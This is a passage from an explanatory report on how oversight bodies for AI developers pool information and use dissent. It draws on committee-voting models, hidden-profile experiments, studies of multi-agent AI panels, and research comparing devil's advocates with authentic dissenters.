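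Hansen and colleagues also used their model to simulate other committees. When the state of the economy was most uncertain, a committee of five insiders was 7 to 11 percentage points more likely than a single insider to choose the right interest rate, and expanding it to nine added only another 1 to 3 points. Outsiders sometimes offset the insiders' preference for high rates, but on average this didn't improve decisions. Hansen and colleagues concluded that a fairly small committee of well-informed insiders works well.

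That conclusion follows partly from the model's assumption that members' private judgments are independent once the true state of the economy is given. This assumption excludes any blind spot that insiders share beyond what the whole committee believes. Suppose each of five insiders is wrong in 10% of meetings. The majority is wrong in only 0.9% of meetings if their errors are independent, but in about 5.1% if half of each insider's errors come from a blind spot that all five share.

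Replacing two of these insiders with outsiders wouldn't fix the blind spot under majority voting, because the remaining three insiders would still outvote them. Outsiders help much more if one member's concern is enough to start an investigation, as was true of the lone biosecurity specialist on the invented panel of three.

### Whether a board should have a designated AI expert

Company boards also mix insiders and outsiders, but they usually keep individual votes secret, as Hansen and McMahon note, so researchers can rarely study them in the same way. The debate about putting an AI expert on the board has therefore relied more on argument than on data.

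*Board Oversight of AI*, a 2026 article by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, gives several reasons for caution about appointing AI experts to boards. Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualifications of a good director, and many of those people have investments or business relationships in the industry. Other directors may also defer to the expert, which would reduce debate, and may see less need to learn about AI themselves. Gesser and colleagues don't oppose appointing such experts, but they think most boards can manage if all directors have basic knowledge of AI and get advice from management and outside specialists.

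Deference to an expert would have to be very harmful to outweigh the benefit of having one. Suppose each of five ordinary directors notices 20% of serious AI problems, independently of the others. Together they notice 67%. Replacing one of them with an expert who notices 80% raises this to 92%. If the other four then leave everything to the expert, the board notices 80%, which is still more than the 67% it noticed without one.

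The concern about learning is more serious. Suppose that without an expert, the five ordinary directors would study AI, and that this would raise each one's chance of noticing a problem from 20% to 30%. Together they would notice 83% of problems, slightly more than a board where everyone relied on an expert. But directors might not put in that effort, and a board could require them to learn about AI even with an expert present.

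A conflict of interest does the most harm when the other directors defer to the expert. If they have stopped looking for problems and the expert keeps quiet about a quarter of the problems, only 60% get raised, which is less than the ordinary board raised, assuming its members reported everything they noticed. Li's findings suggest that rejecting every expert with ties to the field would be a mistake, but the committees in those findings had other reviewers who could object. A board with one AI expert may have nobody else who can tell when the expert is too lenient.

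Gesser and colleagues, advising companies in general, say that very few depend on AI enough to need an expert director. AI developers are the clearest exceptions. Relying on management instead is also less attractive at these developers, because the managers who brief the board are responsible for the systems it is supposed to question. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from company officers. That protection helps a director who is sued over a missed danger, but it doesn't help the board find the danger in time.

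A board that appointed two AI experts with different backgrounds and no shared employer or investor would be less likely to rely on only one of them. The other directors would hear the experts' disagreements, and a conflict of interest that silenced one expert might not affect the other. The medical-school experiment gives some reason to expect both experts to be more critical than the other directors. But two experts who trained in the same research group could share a blind spot and still make the board more confident. If suitable candidates are as scarce as Gesser and colleagues say, finding two who differ in these ways will be even harder than finding one.

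## Why groups fail to pool what their members know

Two AI experts with different backgrounds help a board only if the other directors hear what each of them knows. Research on group discussion suggests they may not, because groups tend to talk about *shared information*, the facts that all members had before the discussion, and to neglect *unshared information*, which only one member has. A body whose members cover different areas has more unshared information, so it has more to lose from this habit.

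### A hidden profile

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) illustrates the problem with three judges who must choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and candidate B has three merits and six faults. If every point matters equally, A is better. But each judge knows all of A's faults and all of B's merits, and only two of A's merits and two of B's faults.

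| Points known | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's merits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A's faults | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B's merits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B's faults | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each judge sees more faults than merits in A and more merits than faults in B, so they would all vote for B, the wrong candidate. They can discover that A is better only by telling one another what they know.

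The same thing could happen when three reviewers decide whether an AI developer should release a model. Suppose the developer's briefing gives them all the same three reasons to release it. On their own, a cyberattack specialist has found two weaknesses in the model's safeguards, a biosecurity specialist has found two others, and a former safety inspector has found two procedures that the developer skipped. Each reviewer knows three reasons to release the model and two to delay it, so all three lean towards release, even though together they know six reasons to delay. Unless they tell each other what they found, they will vote the same way as three cyberattack specialists who had all found the same two weaknesses and so knew only two reasons to delay.

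In real decisions, reasons rarely have equal weight. A reviewer who has found a problem serious enough to stop the release by itself will already favour delay. The profile stays hidden when each finding looks tolerable on its own but not alongside the others.

### How often groups fail

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced this kind of experiment. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the others had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, although together the four members had all the information. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

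The best candidate was chosen by 83% of groups when all members had read everything, but by 18% when the information was split among them. In one version of the split, 61% of members favoured the same weaker candidate before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. After these discussions, members remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read beforehand, but not significantly more of the bad ones.

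The initial balance of opinion decided most outcomes. Across the experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and that candidate won in 43 of them. Seven groups found the best candidate despite the split, and all seven happened to include at least two members who favoured that candidate from the start. Dividing the members' initial support between the two weaker candidates didn't help, although a 2006 experiment found that disagreement before the discussion can help.

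Later studies have mostly found the same. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making*, combined 65 of them and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. A group that would succeed 80% of the time with full information would then succeed about 33% of the time with a hidden profile if the figure compares odds, as such analyses often do, or 10% of the time if it compares probabilities. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, report success rates mostly between 0% and 30% for groups without special help. The experiments they reviewed covered business, medical and criminal cases, and some participants were senior practitioners.

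*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covered team information sharing more broadly, across 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, whatever the type of task or measure of performance. This is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because teams that are doing well may find it easier to talk openly.

### Why the decisive facts don't come up

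Stasser and Titus's explanation begins with simple probability. Suppose each of n members mentions any given fact they know with probability p, independently of the others. An unshared fact comes up with probability p, but a shared one comes up unless all n members fail to mention it:

P(shared fact comes up) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three reviewers and p = 0.3, a shared fact comes up 66% of the time and an unshared one 30% of the time. In the release example, the discussion would include on average 2.0 of the three reasons to release the model and 1.8 of the six reasons to delay. The discussion would therefore slightly favour release, even though the evidence favours delay by two to one. It would favour delay only if p were above about 0.38.

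Adding three members who have read only the briefing would make this worse. The reasons to release would then come up 88% of the time, but the reasons to delay would come up no more often than before. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on shared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

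Members also have social reasons to stick to what everyone already knows. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members may think more highly of one another's abilities when they exchange facts they all know. Experts, leaders and other high-status members have less need to impress, and they bring up unshared facts more than others do. A junior engineer on an oversight body may therefore be less likely to mention something that the eminent outsiders don't know.

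An unshared fact is still at a disadvantage after someone mentions it. Brodbeck and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave more credit to facts that other members could confirm and to facts they had brought to the discussion themselves. People hearing an unshared fact for the first time have neither reason to credit it. Groups also repeat shared facts more often, and repetition can distort judgement even when people know it is happening.

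Fiedler and colleagues showed this without any group discussion. They described four imaginary applicants for a room in a shared flat, including one with four good points and two bad ones and another with three of each. People who received each point once rated the stronger applicant 59 out of 100 on average and the weaker one 46. Another 84 people listened to recordings that repeated some points in slightly different words, so that they heard mostly good things about the weaker applicant and mostly bad things about the stronger one. They rated the weaker applicant about eight points higher than the stronger one. The gap was just as large among listeners told to ignore repetitions. A chair who points out that the group has heard an argument before may therefore achieve little.

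### Settling on a view too early

Groups often exchange opinions when they should be exchanging evidence. Brodbeck and colleagues cite a study of juries in which about a third voted early and frequently, while another third reviewed the evidence before discussing the verdict. In another study, groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, and their members exchanged opinions but paid little attention to anything else. An oversight body with a long agenda could easily do the same, particularly if everyone seems to agree at the start.

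A group can discuss all the relevant facts and still choose wrongly because of how each member judges them. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2003 without a live discussion. Participants read partial information that pointed to the wrong choice, stated a preference, and then read the transcript of an invented discussion that contained all the facts. Few found the right answer. They judged the facts that supported their first preference to be of higher quality than the facts against it.

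In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) replaced the transcript with plain lists of facts so that the style of a discussion could not interfere. Participants had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship.

| What participants did before choosing | Chose the best candidate |
| --- | --- |
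| Individuals: read one misleading list, stated a preference, then read two more lists | 25% |
| Individuals: read all three lists together | 78% |
| Individuals: read one complete list | 87% |
| Groups: read one misleading list each, stated a preference, then talked | 7% |
| Groups: read one complete list each, stated a preference, then talked | 100% |

People in the first two rows of the table eventually had the same three lists. The main difference was that those in the first row had already formed a view.

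Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how well groups would do if discussion brought out every fact but each member still had only a 25% chance of choosing correctly. A group of three that followed its majority would be right 16% of the time. Even if one correct member could always persuade the other two, the group would be right only 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). However, the 25% figure comes from only 16 people, and the researchers had introduced the first list as the participant's own information, which may have made people trust it more.

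This result complicates the case for having reviewers judge separately. The mammography experiment in which radiologists repeated an AI's mistakes is a good reason to keep reviewers from seeing one another's verdicts. But a reviewer who reaches a verdict on partial evidence may be reluctant to change it. An oversight body could reduce both problems by having members separately write down what they have found, and asking for verdicts only after everyone has read all the notes. Members would still form private opinions, but they would have less of a public position to defend.

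Other explanations don't involve early preferences. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload among the causes, since participants may have too much to remember. Members may also withhold facts on purpose. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question the usual assumption that group members cooperate. Faulmüller and colleagues cite an experiment in which members were more reluctant to give up their first preference when competing with one another. On an AI oversight body, an employee may withhold facts out of worry about a promotion, and an outsider may do so because of a confidentiality agreement with another developer.

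### What helps

Brodbeck and colleagues noticed that remedies aimed at only one or two of these causes mostly failed or gave mixed results, while the successful ones tackled several at once. This makes it hard to say how much any single remedy contributes.

Telling members what each of them is expert in addresses several causes, because they then know whom to ask and have some grounds for believing a fact that nobody else can confirm. Stewart and Stasser found in 1995 that groups discuss more unshared information when members know one another's areas of expertise, and another experiment from that year found that such groups also solve hidden profiles more often. An oversight body could simply start the meeting with a statement of what each member has examined. The benefit shrinks if experts stray outside their own fields, because they then tend to repeat what everyone knows.

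Listing the evidence before anyone states a preference should keep a group from settling too early, but it can't remove the preferences that members have already formed in private. Faulmüller and colleagues mention an experiment in which a procedure that made groups wait to compare preferences got them to share more information but didn't improve their decisions.

Brodbeck and colleagues also recommend, based on a 1996 experiment by Hollingshead, that groups rank all the options. A group that only has to choose one may never discuss an option that nobody favours at first. When a developer wants to release a model, for example, an oversight body might have to rank full release, release to a few vetted customers, and delay. Members would then have to discuss the options that the developer didn't propose.

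More time should help in theory, because a group eventually runs out of shared facts to mention and has to move on to unshared ones. Experiments have found this to some extent, but groups can also spend the extra time repeating themselves. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, gave groups up to 15 minutes to solve a hidden profile. The successful groups typically took 9.3 minutes and the unsuccessful ones 8.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

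A leader can make better use of discussion time by asking for facts and repeating the ones that only one member knew. In studies of medical teams discussing a diagnosis, experienced leaders did this more and more as the discussion went on, and teams whose leaders did so made better decisions. *Group dynamics findings from coordination in problem solving and decision making meetings* (2012) reports that groups with one leader did better on a hidden profile than groups with none or two. But Brodbeck and colleagues conclude that forceful leaders improve decisions only if they have enough information to favour the right option. In a hidden profile they usually don't, and a forceful leader who favours the wrong option makes the group do worse than it would under a leader who invites contributions. The chair of an AI oversight body has often spent the most time with the developer's management,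 and so may well start out favouring release.

Groups can also adopt habits that help them pool information. *Manipulating a synchronous or separatist group orientation to improve performance* found that groups that valued uniqueness solved a hidden profile more often than groups that valued similarity, and repeated more unshared information. Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) combined 94 studies and found that remote teams shared more unique information but were generally less open with one another. An oversight body might therefore collect findings in writing and keep its meetings for arguing about them.

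### Panels of AI agents

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work on a problem together, and an oversight body could use such a panel as reviewers. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether AI agents pool information better than people do. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four agents must choose a safe place to go, and one route crosses a bridge. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

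The researchers tested 15 models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When the facts were split among several agents, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%. Part of this gap exists because the researchers kept only those machine-written tasks that GPT-4.1 could solve with full information but couldn't solve alone with partial information. That filter doesn't explain why discussion failed to close the gap.

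Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. With full information, GPT-4.1 was right more often than people were (73% vs. 60%). But when the information was split among the members of a group, groups of GPT-4.1 agents did worse after discussion than groups of people (23% vs. 39%). The GPT-4.1 groups improved when the researchers told the agents that their information differed (37%) or told them to share everything they had (47%), but they fell well short of an agent with full information.

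Stronger interventions worked much better. The researchers tried several on 18 of the tasks.

| Accuracy after discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain. Human committees could easily copy this procedure.

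Human panels might gain less than the AI agents did from a rule that everyone must disclose their findings. The agents almost always chose correctly once all the facts were shared, so their main failing was not sharing them. In the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, people who started with a misleading view still chose wrongly three times out of four after seeing every fact. The tasks were different, and a fact about a flooded bridge is probably harder to explain away than a professor's good qualities. Still, a disclosure rule looks like a nearly complete remedy for AI panels and a partial one for human panels.

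Larger AI panels did worse, as the formula for shared and unshared facts would suggest. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for groups of three and by less than one point for groups of seven, although the larger groups were tested on only a few tasks, which differed from those given to the smaller groups. Longer discussion didn't reliably help, and GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15. Instructing one agent in a group of four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

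Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, had a separate program steer a discussion among AI agents. The simplest version followed a few fixed rules. If the agents were confident but had heard little new evidence, it had one of them challenge the leading answer. If they disagreed, it asked the agent furthest from the group to explain why. If they were repeating themselves, it asked for a new fact, and otherwise it called on whoever had said least. On HiddenBench, these rules raised average accuracy across 12 models from 26% with ordinary turn-taking to 83%, compared with 70% when agents had all the facts and didn't discuss them. Two more elaborate controllers, a trained neural network and a language model, did slightly worse than the fixed rules.

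Better models had not solved the problem by themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, found the right answer in 95% of tasks with full information, but in only 43% when the facts were split and the agents took turns. With the fixed rules, it solved every task. The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks about planning group travel, where the fixed rules raised average accuracy from 50% to 65%.

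A human chair may not be able to match all of the program's success. Before each turn, the program tried out every possible intervention, compared the results and kept one, while a chair gets a single attempt. But the rules are easy to follow, and the most useful was simply to ask quieter agents for their evidence. Accuracy fell furthest when Babu and colleagues removed that step.

### Whether real bodies behave like laboratory groups

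Most of the human experiments used students who barely knew one another, and the researchers arranged the facts so that the group would start out wrong. Outside the laboratory, shared and unshared information may usually point the same way, so a group that ignored the unshared facts would still get the right answer. Brodbeck and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that researchers had no good way to recognise a hidden profile in a real organisation and had done little field research. The experiments show how groups handle hidden profiles but don't measure how often groups face them.

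AI oversight bodies may face this problem more often than most committees do, because most of their shared information comes from the developer's briefing, and the developer usually wants to go ahead. Doubts are more likely to come from what individual members have found or know from their own field. Fiedler and colleagues describe roughly this arrangement, though in oversight bodies it arises without an experimenter planning it.

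The objection about strangers has some support. In *Group composition and decision making*, groups of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had clues of their own. People may find it easier to mention or question an odd fact among acquaintances. An oversight body that meets only a few times a year might then pool information poorly at first and improve as its members get to know one another.

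Groups of strangers can still succeed. Of the 44 that Sharika and colleagues analysed, 23 found the right answer, which is far above the range in the earlier review. It may have helped that the researchers told participants that one candidate was best and that every attribute counted equally, and let them bring notes. Real reviewers would usually have notes too, but nobody could tell them how much each piece of evidence should count.

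Professional experience seems to do little to prevent this failure. Brodbeck and colleagues conclude from experiments with medical teams and auditors that people don't automatically learn to pool information by repeatedly making group decisions. These experiments are closer to AI oversight than the student elections are, but they still used cases that researchers had constructed.

Laboratory groups also have the advantage that the unshared facts in a hidden profile are true. On a real oversight body, a finding that only one member knows about might be a misreading of a test log, so it is reasonable for colleagues to want confirmation before they act on it. Unlike a laboratory group, a real body can check the finding. It can adjourn, ask the developer for the log or have a second member repeat the test. It can also learn whether it has a pooling problem by collecting each member's written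 findings before a meeting and comparing them with the minutes afterwards.

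## Assigned devil's advocates and real disagreement

A chair may see from written findings that every member leans towards the same decision. The chair could then ask one of them to be a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. This is much easier than appointing someone who disagrees. Disagreement from someone who believes what they are arguing is called *authentic dissent*.

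The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 so that someone would argue against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts its history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud and believed it. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

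### Nemeth's experiments

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing them in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed an injury lawsuit by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and everyone started out favouring less than $150,000. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had prepared. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for high compensation, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the researchers' request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same words.

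Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had written, and noted which side each thought supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most original thoughts and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position than this group did. In Nemeth's view, they seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

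Role-play may have this effect because it gives people an argument to rebut without much reason to doubt themselves. They answer the objections and feel they have tested their decision. On an oversight body, the minutes would then show that a critic had spoken and the members had replied, when the exercise had only made them more confident. However, the comparison Nemeth describes is with people who faced a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic at all.

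Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, which might have been the problem. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in every group. The accomplice appeared sincere in some groups and was a devil's advocate in others. Participants with a devil's advocate either didn't know the accomplice's own opinion, knew it was the opposite of the one argued, or knew it was the same.

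Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. What participants knew about the advocate's real opinion made no difference.

The most surprising comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position. They held the same view, everyone knew it, and they made the same arguments. The only difference was that the researchers had asked the devil's advocate to argue the position, yet that request removed the benefit. A chair who knows that a member has doubts about a release should therefore probably invite that member to explain them, and avoid describing this as playing devil's advocate. A member who fills a seat reserved for "the sceptic" might have the same trouble being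 taken seriously, although Nemeth and colleagues didn't test that.

Part of the discount that people apply to a devil's advocate is reasonable. Suppose one release in twenty has a serious flaw, and a sincere reviewer objects to 70% of flawed releases and 20% of sound ones. An objection from this reviewer raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 16%:

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.16

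A devil's advocate objects to every release, so the objection itself leaves the probability at 5%, and colleagues can learn only from the arguments. But this can't explain why participants discounted an advocate who was publicly known to agree with the arguments.

Both experiments have limits as a guide to oversight. The "sincere" dissenters were also following a script, so the experiments show the effect of seeming sincere. In practice, a real dissenter may also prepare better and give up less easily. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues this, pointing out that devil's advocates have little to gain from challenging the majority zealously. That would make the advantage of real dissent larger than the one Nemeth measured. But Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, and more ideas don't necessarily lead to a better decision. An award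 for pain and suffering also has no correct value to check against.

### Real and assigned dissent together

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, whom they put into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others one member had chosen differently from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate and some didn't, so the researchers could estimate the effects of real and assigned dissent separately.

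One study measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation. Members have much more reason to doubt their own conclusion when a colleague has honestly reached a different one than when a colleague is arguing on instruction.

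In three experiments reported in *Biased information search in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that the more members of a group had chosen the same option beforehand, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. The pattern held among managers too. An oversight body that unanimously favours a release might therefore learn little from asking the developer for further documents, because it would tend to ask for reassuring ones.

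An oversight body can use both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. People often keep putting money into a failing option because they have already backed it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups kept funding a failing option less when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate. A developer that has spent a year on a model is similarly tempted to continue, and a body that approved each earlier stage may be too.

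### How disagreement helps when everyone is wrong

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps a group even when no member has the right answer. They gave groups of three students a hidden profile task, which was to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven merits and three faults, and each of the others had four merits and six faults. But each student knew only three merits and three faults of the best candidate, and four merits and two faults of each of the others, so the best candidate looked worst.

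The students studied their information and privately named a favourite candidate. The researchers then grouped them according to those choices. The analysis covered 135 groups. Of these, 19 had received all the information at the start, and all 19 chose the best candidate. The other 116 had to pool what they knew.

| Members' views before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate | Facts about the best candidate that came up |
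| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% | 46% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% | 58% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% | 77% |

The 19-point gain from disagreement among people who were all wrong has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the effect could be quite small. The further gain from having one member who was right is more certain. Most of these groups ended up agreeing with that member, even though the member knew no more than the others and couldn't prove the point alone.

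The way the researchers divided the information suggests how members with different wrong views can correct one another. Suppose the three members favour candidates A, B and D. A's supporter knows four merits and two faults of A. The other two members each know two more faults, and they have a reason to mention them because they favour someone else. Once they do, A has four merits and six faults. The same happens to B and D, and the group has to reconsider the candidate nobody wanted. If all three favour A from the start, nobody has much reason to bring up A's faults. One unanimous group in the experiment compared preferences and chose without exchanging any facts.

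Recordings of the discussions fit this account. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% in unanimous groups, and repeated them more often. They were also less biased towards shared facts and facts that supported their first preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the fuller discussion. They don't think longer discussion would be enough without less bias, because other experiments had got groups to discuss more without improving their decisions.

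Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, ran a modified version of the pilot task with 30 groups of acquaintances and found a somewhat different mechanism. Disagreement again led to better decisions, but only in groups that had not been trained to avoid the usual mistakes. Members who disagreed put forward more one-sided facts but judged what they heard more fairly, and the quality of the decision depended on the judging. Because each condition had only five groups, the experiment gives modest support for the benefit of disagreement and does not settle the reason for it.

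In their original 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from splitting a group between two wrong candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Two pairs of allies may influence each other differently than a lone dissenter and a majority do. There may also have been too little disagreement to matter. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members different information, but the members' actual preferences matched the intended split in at most 15 of 57 groups.

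That difficulty affects complementary selection, because people who know different things don't necessarily disagree. The cyberattack specialist, the biosecurity specialist and the former safety inspector in the earlier example had each found different problems, but all three leaned towards release. In the pilot experiment they would count as a unanimous group, and such groups succeeded 7% of the time. An appointer who wants disagreement has to look for people who tend to reach different conclusions as well as people with different expertise.

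The researchers could do this easily because they knew each student's view of the pilots before forming the groups. Appointers choose members long before anyone knows which decisions will come up, so they would have to rely on general attitudes, such as how dangerous a candidate thinks AI is. Two people who differ on that can still agree about a particular model.

The number of options matters too. If a body can only release a model or delay it, two members who disagree can't both be wrong, so the middle row of the table could never occur. It could occur if one member argued for full release and another for delay when the best choice was a limited release to vetted customers. Each would have reasons to point out the weaknesses of the other's proposal, and their argument might lead to the limited release.

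### The evidence for assigned critics

Management researchers have generally been more positive about devil's advocates than Nemeth is. Many of their experiments also test *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic attacks the first plan and proposes an alternative. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan reported that groups using either method made better strategic recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, add that groups using either method made better recommendations than their average member would have made alone, while consensus groups did not. Comparing a group with its average member is a fairly weak test, since a group could also just follow its best member.

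A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who weren't (reported in De Dreu and Weingart, 2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning half a century. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies of practising managers favoured dialectical inquiry.

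These results don't contradict Nemeth's, because the comparisons are different. The management experiments mostly compared an assigned critic with consensus or reliance on an expert's plan, and the critic usually led to better results. Nemeth compared assigned critics with real ones and found the assigned critics less effective. The 2002 experiment with employees and managers fits both findings. Real disagreement reduced bias more, but later researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that techniques such as devil's advocacy help. An assigned critic may be the best option for an oversight body whose membership is already fixed, but an appointer who is still choosing members can do better by including people who really disagree.

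A more serious problem with applying the management experiments to oversight is that the members of those groups all received the same information, as Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*. The critic may only have made each person think harder about facts they already had. That is useful, but the experiments don't show that a critic would get an engineer to mention a failed test that nobody else knows about.

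Greitemeyer and colleagues tested assigned advocacy with 28 groups of three students, each of which made four decisions. In half of the groups, each member argued for a different assigned option, and members switched every three minutes until each had argued for all three. These groups mentioned 44% of the unshared facts, compared with 38% in groups that talked freely. This advantage grew with practice, but the groups with assigned advocates did not make better decisions.

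The first three decisions were hidden profiles, and the groups solved only 7% of them. They never found the best option unless a member had favoured it at the start. In 76% of cases all three members started out favouring the same wrong option, and role-play did not change those preferences. In the pilot experiment, groups whose members really disagreed but were all wrong found the best candidate 26% of the time. That comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different and the pilot groups could talk for as long as they liked.

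In a later, more encouraging experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, even though members held different information. They caution that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to see from what each member knows. If so, a devil's advocate would help least when members' first impressions are most misleading.

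Some organisations use *red teaming*, in which a team of assigned critics tries to defeat another team's plan. Nemeth, writing in Spirituality & Health, describes it as a pumped-up version of devil's advocacy that often also lacks sincerity. But AI developers also use the term for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and sincerity probably matters much less there. If a red team gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the result is just as alarming whether or not the team expected it. Sincerity matters more when a critic has only an argument to offer, for instance that a safety test measured the wrong thing. An oversight body could therefore rely on assigned critics to attack a model and still need real dissenters to interpret the results.

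In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also suggests a closer substitute for real dissent. She discusses a firm that writes out the case against its own decisions. An oversight body could ask for such a document before each release. The writer would still be arguing an assigned position, but would have to build a full case instead of raising a few objections in a meeting.

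### What disagreement costs

In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for unanimous groups. The extra time wasn't wasted, since members of the groups that disagreed learned nearly twice as many facts from one another. But a body that reviews many systems might have to drop some reviews to make time for longer arguments about the rest.

Assigning a devil's advocate can also damage relations between members. Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in groups with a devil's advocate than in groups that talked freely, and they worry that the friction could make a good decision harder to carry out. Nemeth thinks organisations like devil's advocates partly because they hope to get the benefits of dissent without the dislike that real dissenters attract, but given this friction, the hope may be misplaced. In the 1986 experiment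 by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, members of consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to go on working together than members of groups with either kind of assigned conflict. Such strains may matter more on an oversight body, whose members may have to work together for years, than among students in a short experiment.

De Dreu and Weingart, who combined many studies of conflict in teams, accept that a little disagreement can make people confront problems, but they find that the benefit breaks down as the conflict intensifies. A study by Lindred Greer and colleagues, described by MacBride (2015) for Stanford's business school, suggests that how members disagree also matters. It covered 120 teams of business students in India and 41 teams at a Dutch financial company. Teams did best when one member or a small minority saw a conflict and raised it so tactfully that the others hardly noticed,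 outperforming both teams in full agreement and teams in which everyone was at odds.

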